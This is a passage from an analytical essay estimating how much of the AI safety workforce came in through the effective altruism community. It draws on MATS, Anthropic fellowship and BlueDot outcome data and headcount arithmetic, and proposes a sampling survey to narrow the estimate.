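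MATS scholars also vary in their commitment to reducing risks from AI. In winter 2023–24, mentors rated the strength of this motivation at 5 out of 10 or less for 15 per cent of scholars. A 5 described someone who might switch focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient. The ratings suggest that MATS does not admit only devoted effective altruists, although a scholar with a low score could still have come through an EA group.

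### Where MATS alumni work

MATS's 2024 survey of alumni from its first four cohorts received 72 replies, a response rate of 46 per cent. Of those who replied, 49 per cent were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. If they were typical, 78 per cent of alumni had stayed in the field. The share could be as low as 36 per cent if none of the people who didn't reply had stayed, or as high as 90 per cent if all of them had.

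Later figures cover more people in less detail. In an advert for its ninth cohort, MATS said that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 alumni were working on AI safety or security. It counted more than 200 at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND and METR, but did not split them by employer. For comparison, McAleese's 2025 technical count was 604. By late 2026 the MATS website gave a figure of 75 per cent for all pre-2026 alumni. The drop from 80 per cent needn't mean that alumni are leaving, since the newest graduates have had less time to find jobs.

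Kidd noted that the 80 per cent included independent researchers, who had no employer and lived on grants. MATS reported that within five months of an extension programme in 2024, 61 per cent of the programme's scholars were working full-time on AI safety and a third were pursuing independent research.

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, but the published results are too inconsistent to use here. It received 123 replies and warned that successful alumni were more likely to answer. The results put 94 per cent of one group of 18 alumni at AI safety organisations and 100 per cent at frontier AI companies. The text gives 50 to 80 per cent or more for safety organisations, but the lowest figure in the table is 83 per cent.

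In the same survey, 32 people said MATS had helped by improving their skills, 30 by strengthening their CV, 24 by giving them professional connections and 21 by giving them a reference from their mentor. Many mentors work for the companies and institutes that fellows later join. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that without a reference from someone whom employers trust, it is "very hard to get ahead". A fellow might therefore answer a public advert, pass the same interviews as everyone else and still get the job partly because a colleague of the people hiring recommended them.

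### Anthropic's fellowship and BlueDot's courses

Anthropic also trains newcomers itself, through a fellowship that need not involve a community nonprofit. Anthropic said at launch that the fellowship would begin with a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and the company supplied the money and mentors. It reports that over 35 per cent of past fellows went on to work full-time on AI safety at Anthropic, and many others joined safety teams elsewhere.

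People can reach the Anthropic Fellows Program through the community, and effective altruists have listed it among their recommended opportunities. Students can also hear about it elsewhere. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from an engineering school's careers office, listed strong programming and an interest in the company's mission as the only requirements, with no need for a PhD, machine learning experience or publications. Anthropic's records might not distinguish a fellow who applied because of the careers office from one who had first spent three years in an EA student group.

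Anthropic publishes more about what fellows achieve than about how they came to apply. It says that over 80 per cent of earlier fellows produced papers, but that figure doesn't show how they entered the field. The fellowship has also expanded beyond safety. The places advertised for January 2027 include tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine learning systems, and people on those tracks may not count as part of the AI safety workforce.

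BlueDot Impact, which teaches introductory courses, usually reaches people earlier than either fellowship. Kidd recommends a BlueDot course to anyone who wants to apply to MATS. He believed applications to BlueDot were growing by about 370 per cent a year, compared with 40 to 70 per cent for MATS.

One of the research managers listed on the MATS website spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners, a baseball team. He changed careers in 2025 after taking BlueDot courses and participating in AI Safety Camp. An employer's list would show him as an analyst from professional sport, a background far from the old network. Under the entry-route rule he is probably a community recruit on the wide list, though his short biography doesn't explain why he signed up for the courses.

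BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, advertises that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. It doesn't define the term or state how many graduates the figure covers. The main difficulty, even with a well-defined figure, is that people take a course because the subject already interests them, so the organisers can't tell which of the participants' later steps the course caused. Someone who used to run BlueDot's AI safety course pointed this out in 2024.

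### The missing comparison with rejected applicants

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety checked what 17 training programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and Anthropic's fellowship, had published about their results. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group, and only two gave a response rate for the surveys behind their claims. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on asking participants.

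The MATS survey shows the weakness of asking alumni what would have happened without the programme. Seventy-eight per cent of respondents thought that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it, but those two words cover a wide range of confidence. Thirty per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend. The specialist inferred that people this keen would probably have entered alignment research anyway. That inference may be hasty, because alumni answered after they knew how valuable the programme had been, and some had savings or a job to return to.

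Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and doesn't claim that they would all have stayed out of the field otherwise. It deliberately picks the strongest applicants, who would presumably take a full-time safety job if they could get one immediately. He added that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed but unpublished investigations of the programme's impact, and that MATS was preparing a new analysis.

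This is a reasonable defence of spending money on MATS, but it weakens the case for crediting MATS with its alumni's entry into the field. If a fellow would have found a safety job a year later anyway, something else had probably already interested them in the field. A coder should then look for that earlier influence, which might be a student group or a professor with no link to the community.

The specialist proposed comparing narrowly accepted applicants with narrowly rejected ones. Selection scores are noisy, so the two groups should be similar in ability, and anyone can check online where most of them ended up. If 60 of 100 narrowly accepted applicants worked in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 45 of 100 narrowly rejected ones, the programme would account for about 15 of the 60 careers. Single cohorts are too small for a reliable answer, so several programmes would have to pool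 their data.

Other commenters objected that a few outstanding fellows produce most of a programme's value, and that the comparison would leave them out because they are never near the cut-off. The specialist answered that outstanding people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Kidd resisted a different proposal, to admit some good applicants by lottery. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years and didn't want to risk a weaker cohort. The mentors, who volunteer their time, also insist on choosing their own fellows. The comparison of near misses avoids both problems because it uses decisions that programmes have already made.

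Any number of the 45 rejected applicants who found safety jobs might have come through EA groups. A programme's effect on an employer's mix of staff depends on who would otherwise have got the job. For example, MATS raises the community's share of a team at Anthropic if the company hires a MATS graduate over an equally good engineer from a bank, but not if the runner-up was another MATS graduate.

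Kidd also suggested a database of everyone working in AI safety that would record how each person entered the field. He wanted to use it to evaluate MATS, but it would be even more useful for measuring the share of people recruited through the community, provided it included the engineers and civil servants who had never applied to a training programme.

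## Estimating the community-recruited share

Nobody has built the database Kidd suggested, so any estimate of the community-recruited share has to combine headcounts with guesses about how people entered the field. Simple arithmetic shows which guesses affect the estimate most.

### Existing staff and newcomers

McAleese's rounded totals for the AI safety workforce are 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Treat these as people, and let *a* be the community-recruited share of the original 400 and *b* its share of the 700 who joined later. If nobody left, the share in 2025 was:

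(400*a* + 700*b*) / 1,100

Both *a* and *b* are assumptions. The table sets *a* at 80 per cent, so the community had recruited 320 of the original 400.

| Community share of newcomers (*b*) | Community recruits in 2025 | Share of workforce in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 390 | 35% |
| 30% | 530 | 48% |
| 50% | 670 | 61% |
| 80% | 880 | 80% |

The number of community recruits rises in every row, even where their share more than halves. So someone who keeps meeting new colleagues from EA groups and someone who finds the field much less dominated by EA could both be right. Community recruits would have become a minority by 2025 only if they made up less than a third of the newcomers.

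The share falls by seven-elevenths of the gap between *a* and *b*, so an error in *a*, the 2022 share, matters as much as an error in *b*, the share among newcomers. The best evidence on *a* is Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, in which 60 per cent of respondents named a programme it funded as a main influence. If community recruits were three times as likely as others to be in that sample, 60 per cent would correspond to a true share of 33 per cent. With *a* at 33 per cent and *b* at 30, the share falls by only two points. But the 60 per cent also misses some community recruits, so 80 per cent isn't an absurd value for *a*.

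Some of the original 400 must also have left. If *d* people left and the community had recruited a share *c* of them, the formula becomes:

(400*a* − *dc* + (700 + *d*)*b*) / 1,100

The number of newcomers rises to 700 + *d* because the field had to replace the people who left as well as grow.

Two sources suggest that about a fifth of people leave AI safety. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships and found that around 80 per cent of the fellows were still working in AI safety. *MATS alumni impact analysis* put the figure at 78 per cent among MATS alumni who replied. Neither is a good measure of how many of the 2022 staff had left by 2025. Many of the fellows had finished recently, and the researcher who compiled the profiles judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety.

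Suppose 80 of the 400 left, with *a* at 80 per cent and *b* at 30. The 2025 share would be 45 per cent instead of 48 if community recruits and others left at the same rate, 43 per cent if everyone who left was a community recruit, and 50 per cent if none was. Departures on this scale affect the estimate much less than the choice of *a* and *b* does.

### An estimate by employer

Another approach is to guess a share for each type of employer and weight it by the number of staff. This table uses McAleese's technical headcounts for 2025 with deliberately low and high guesses.

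| Employer | Technical staff | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | 90 | 25% | 60% |
| Universities | 136 | 10% | 50% |
| Governments | 51 | 20% | 60% |
| Nonprofits, start-ups and others | 327 | 60% | 90% |
| All technical staff | 604 | 40% | 74% |

Nonprofits and start-ups have more than half the staff, so the guess about their community-recruited share largely determines the estimate for the whole technical workforce. Raising that share from 60 to 90 per cent, with the other low guesses unchanged, adds 16 percentage points to the low estimate, while raising the government share from 20 to 60 per cent adds about three. Even 60 per cent may be too high for nonprofits and start-ups, since the group includes interpretability and security start-ups, which can hire ordinary engineers. If the share is 40 per cent, the low estimate drops to 29 per cent.

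There is little evidence to replace these guesses. For governments, classifying the British institute's leaders, of whom there are only nine, gave a range of 11 to 67 per cent, which is wider than the guess. For universities, the closest figure is that 16 per cent of 2026 conference papers had a known safety organisation or funder behind them, but this counts papers rather than people and includes some papers from companies. For companies, Ben West's impression of trust and safety teams mostly concerns staff whom McAleese didn't count.

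The fellowship profiles are more useful, at least with the wide list of community organisations, which includes training programmes. If 80 per cent of 600 fellows work in AI safety, that is 480 people. If all of them worked at organisations McAleese listed, they would make up 44 per cent of the 2025 workforce, not counting anyone who came only through a student group or LessWrong. If only half did, the share would be 22 per cent.

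These figures aren't a strict minimum, because a fellowship doesn't always bring someone into the field. Some fellows already had safety jobs, and others might have been following a supervisor's advice. But the figures from the wide list make a community share of 10 or 15 per cent hard to believe for the workforce McAleese counted.

### How much direct hiring could explain

The community's share of the workforce can change if jobs move towards employers that take fewer community recruits, or if each type of employer starts hiring differently.

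The first change barely affected the community-recruited share of the technical workforce McAleese counted. If researchers without a listed organisation in 2022 are treated like nonprofit staff, the low guesses give a share of 41 per cent in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2025, and the high guesses give 74 per cent in both years. Companies, universities and governments together employed nearly the same fraction of technical staff at both dates, so the share could have fallen a lot only if employers changed whom they hired.

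McAleese's tables can also be used to estimate the most that direct hiring could have lowered the community-recruited share if other employers' recruiting hadn't changed. The listed workforce, technical and non-technical, grew by 730 between the two counts. Companies, universities and governments accounted for 275 of that growth, and nonprofits, start-ups and others for 455. Assuming again that the share was 80 per cent in 2022, it would have fallen to 60 per cent if none of the 275 were community recruits but 80 per cent of the 455 were.

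Based on those counts, direct hiring by the three sectors alone can't account for a fall in the community-recruited share from 80 per cent to 48. Nonprofits and start-ups would also have had to hire more outsiders. But the calculation uses net growth, so it would miss any outsiders a company hired to replace departing community recruits.

The estimate also depends on McAleese's low figures for companies. Olson counted 373 safety staff where McAleese counted 90. If the 283 extra people were all outsiders hired since 2022, the community-recruited share would fall to 48 per cent. This assumption is extreme, since OpenAI and Google already had staff working on misuse in 2022, but it shows how much a reliable company headcount would improve the estimate.

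### Adding academics to the total

The choice of whom to count can change the estimated share more than any plausible hiring trend. If community recruits made up 530 of 1,100 people, their share would be 48 per cent. Adding 1,000 academic authors, 10 per cent of whom are community recruits, would lower it to 30 per cent (630 of 2,100), even though no one had been hired.

Counting authors as full-time staff exaggerates the drop in the community-recruited share. If each author spends a fifth of the working week on safety, the 1,000 authors amount to 200 full-time equivalents, and the share is 42 per cent.

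The number of authors is just as uncertain. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* counts 1,233 repeat safety authors and 9,634 safety authors in all. If 10 per cent of authors are again assumed to be community recruits, and none is already on McAleese's lists, adding the repeat authors as full members of the workforce gives a community-recruited share of 28 per cent, while adding all the safety authors gives 14 per cent.

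Some of these academics would also belong in the 2022 count. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 were already doing the same research then, and the community had also recruited 10 per cent of them. The community-recruited share would still have fallen, but from 41 per cent to 30, rather than the drop from 80 to 30 that results from including these academics only in the later count.

### Other reasons the share might fall

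If people stop calling themselves effective altruists, a survey that asks about identity can show a fall in the community-recruited share even when the share hasn't changed. Of 398 effective altruists surveyed in December 2023 and January 2024, 31 per cent said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. If all 530 community recruits in the 48 per cent case had once used the label and 31 per cent of them dropped it, a count based on labels would put the share at 33 per cent. Asking how people entered the field avoids this problem, provided they answer candidly.

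Training programmes can also bring in outsiders, since earlier involvement in AI safety did little to predict which applicants MATS mentors wanted. If MATS introduces a newcomer to the field and she then joins Anthropic, a fall in the share on the narrow list might seem to result from company hiring, even though a community programme recruited her.

A study would need to record each person's entry route and first safety employer to separate these effects. Suppose outsiders rose from 20 to 50 per cent of new staff at nonprofits, and from 20 to 70 per cent at companies. The 30-point rise common to both would suggest a wider cause, such as the interest that followed ChatGPT. 80,000 Hours credits some of the field's growth to that interest, along with the community's own efforts. The extra 20 points at companies would be better evidence that direct hiring had an effect.

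Even this comparison could mislead, because the employers compete for the same people. If Anthropic hired community recruits who would otherwise have joined nonprofits, those nonprofits might have had to recruit from outside the community. Company hiring would then have helped to diversify the nonprofits, but the comparison would wrongly attribute that effect to ChatGPT.

### A study that would narrow the range

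A better estimate would start with a list of everyone doing AI safety work, sorted by sector. McAleese's list of organisations is a good basis, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh publish a list of labs and researchers that could fill some gaps. But they made their list to collect papers, so it includes a NeurIPS workshop, which has no staff, and Google Research and Meta, where most people work on other things. Researchers would have to ask the larger employers which staff spend at least half their time on safety.

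Conference papers could help identify academics who are on neither list. Silva and Oduro found 97 per cent of their safety papers at machine learning and language processing conferences, so also searching AI ethics conferences would add few people under their definition.

The researchers would then choose people at random from the list. For a margin of five percentage points either way, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, the number of answers they need is:

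*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.05²

Here *p* is the true share. The sample size *n* is largest, at 385 people, when *p* is 50 per cent. A small workforce requires a smaller sample, because the sample covers a good part of it. Dividing *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1)/*N*, where *N* is the size of the workforce, gives 285 people for a workforce of 1,100 and 341 for one of 3,000.

Comparing sectors would require a larger sample. The study would need about 557 people, or half the listed workforce, to get the same margin of error separately for companies, universities, governments and everyone else in McAleese's tables.

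Getting 285 answers by emailing strangers would be hard. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) got responses from only 6.2 per cent of the AI researchers who received its invitation, despite offering each a $50 voucher. *Expert Survey* (2025), on priorities for AI reliability and security research, invited 515 researchers and got 53 responses, even with three reminders. At a response rate of 10 per cent, a study would have to invite 2,850 people to get 285 answers, more than twice the workforce McAleese counted.

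Personal invitations and higher payments can get much higher response rates, such as the roughly 90 per cent in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey. Support from employers would also help. The invitation shouldn't mention effective altruism, because people with strong feelings about it might be especially likely to answer or to refuse. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* took a similar precaution by telling researchers only that its survey was about AI.

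The five-point margin covers only random sampling error, so the study would also have to follow up with people who didn't reply. Suppose it samples 400 people and 280 answer, half of them community recruits. The researchers pick 40 of the other 120 at random, then phone them or search public sources until they can classify each one. If 12 of the 40 are community recruits, the estimate for non-respondents is 30 per cent, and the estimate for the whole sample is 44 per cent instead of the 50 per cent found among respondents. The margin would be slightly wider than five points, but the estimate would probably be more accurate.

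The questionnaire can be short because it needs to cover little more than when and how each person entered AI safety, but the wording of the date question matters. *Studying People to Study AI* asked about years of research on "AI or AI-related topics". That suited its purpose, but a roboticist who moved into safety last year could truthfully answer 15 years, which would not show when they entered the field.

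Two people should code the answers independently without seeing the respondent's employer, because a coder who knows that someone works at a project funded by Coefficient Giving may treat a vague answer as evidence of community recruitment. They should also report how far their agreement exceeds chance. If each coder labels half the people community recruits, they will agree about half the time by chance, so an agreement rate of 85 per cent overstates how reliable the coding is.

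A study of entry routes should record unanswered questions as missing data. In its analysis of alumni outcomes, MATS treated a blank answer about funding as no funding. Handling entry routes the same way would count everyone who skipped the question as recruited from outside the community.

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, released their anonymised responses and a tool for analysing them. A study of entry routes would need to be more cautious, because an employer's name and a start date could identify someone on a small team.

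One survey of current staff can't fully reconstruct the workforce of 2022, because it misses everyone who has left. The researchers would also need to sample people from 2022 staff lists, including those who now do other work. If each share has a five-point margin of error, the change between them has a margin of about seven points. The study could easily detect a fall from 80 per cent to 48, but not one from 50 to 45.
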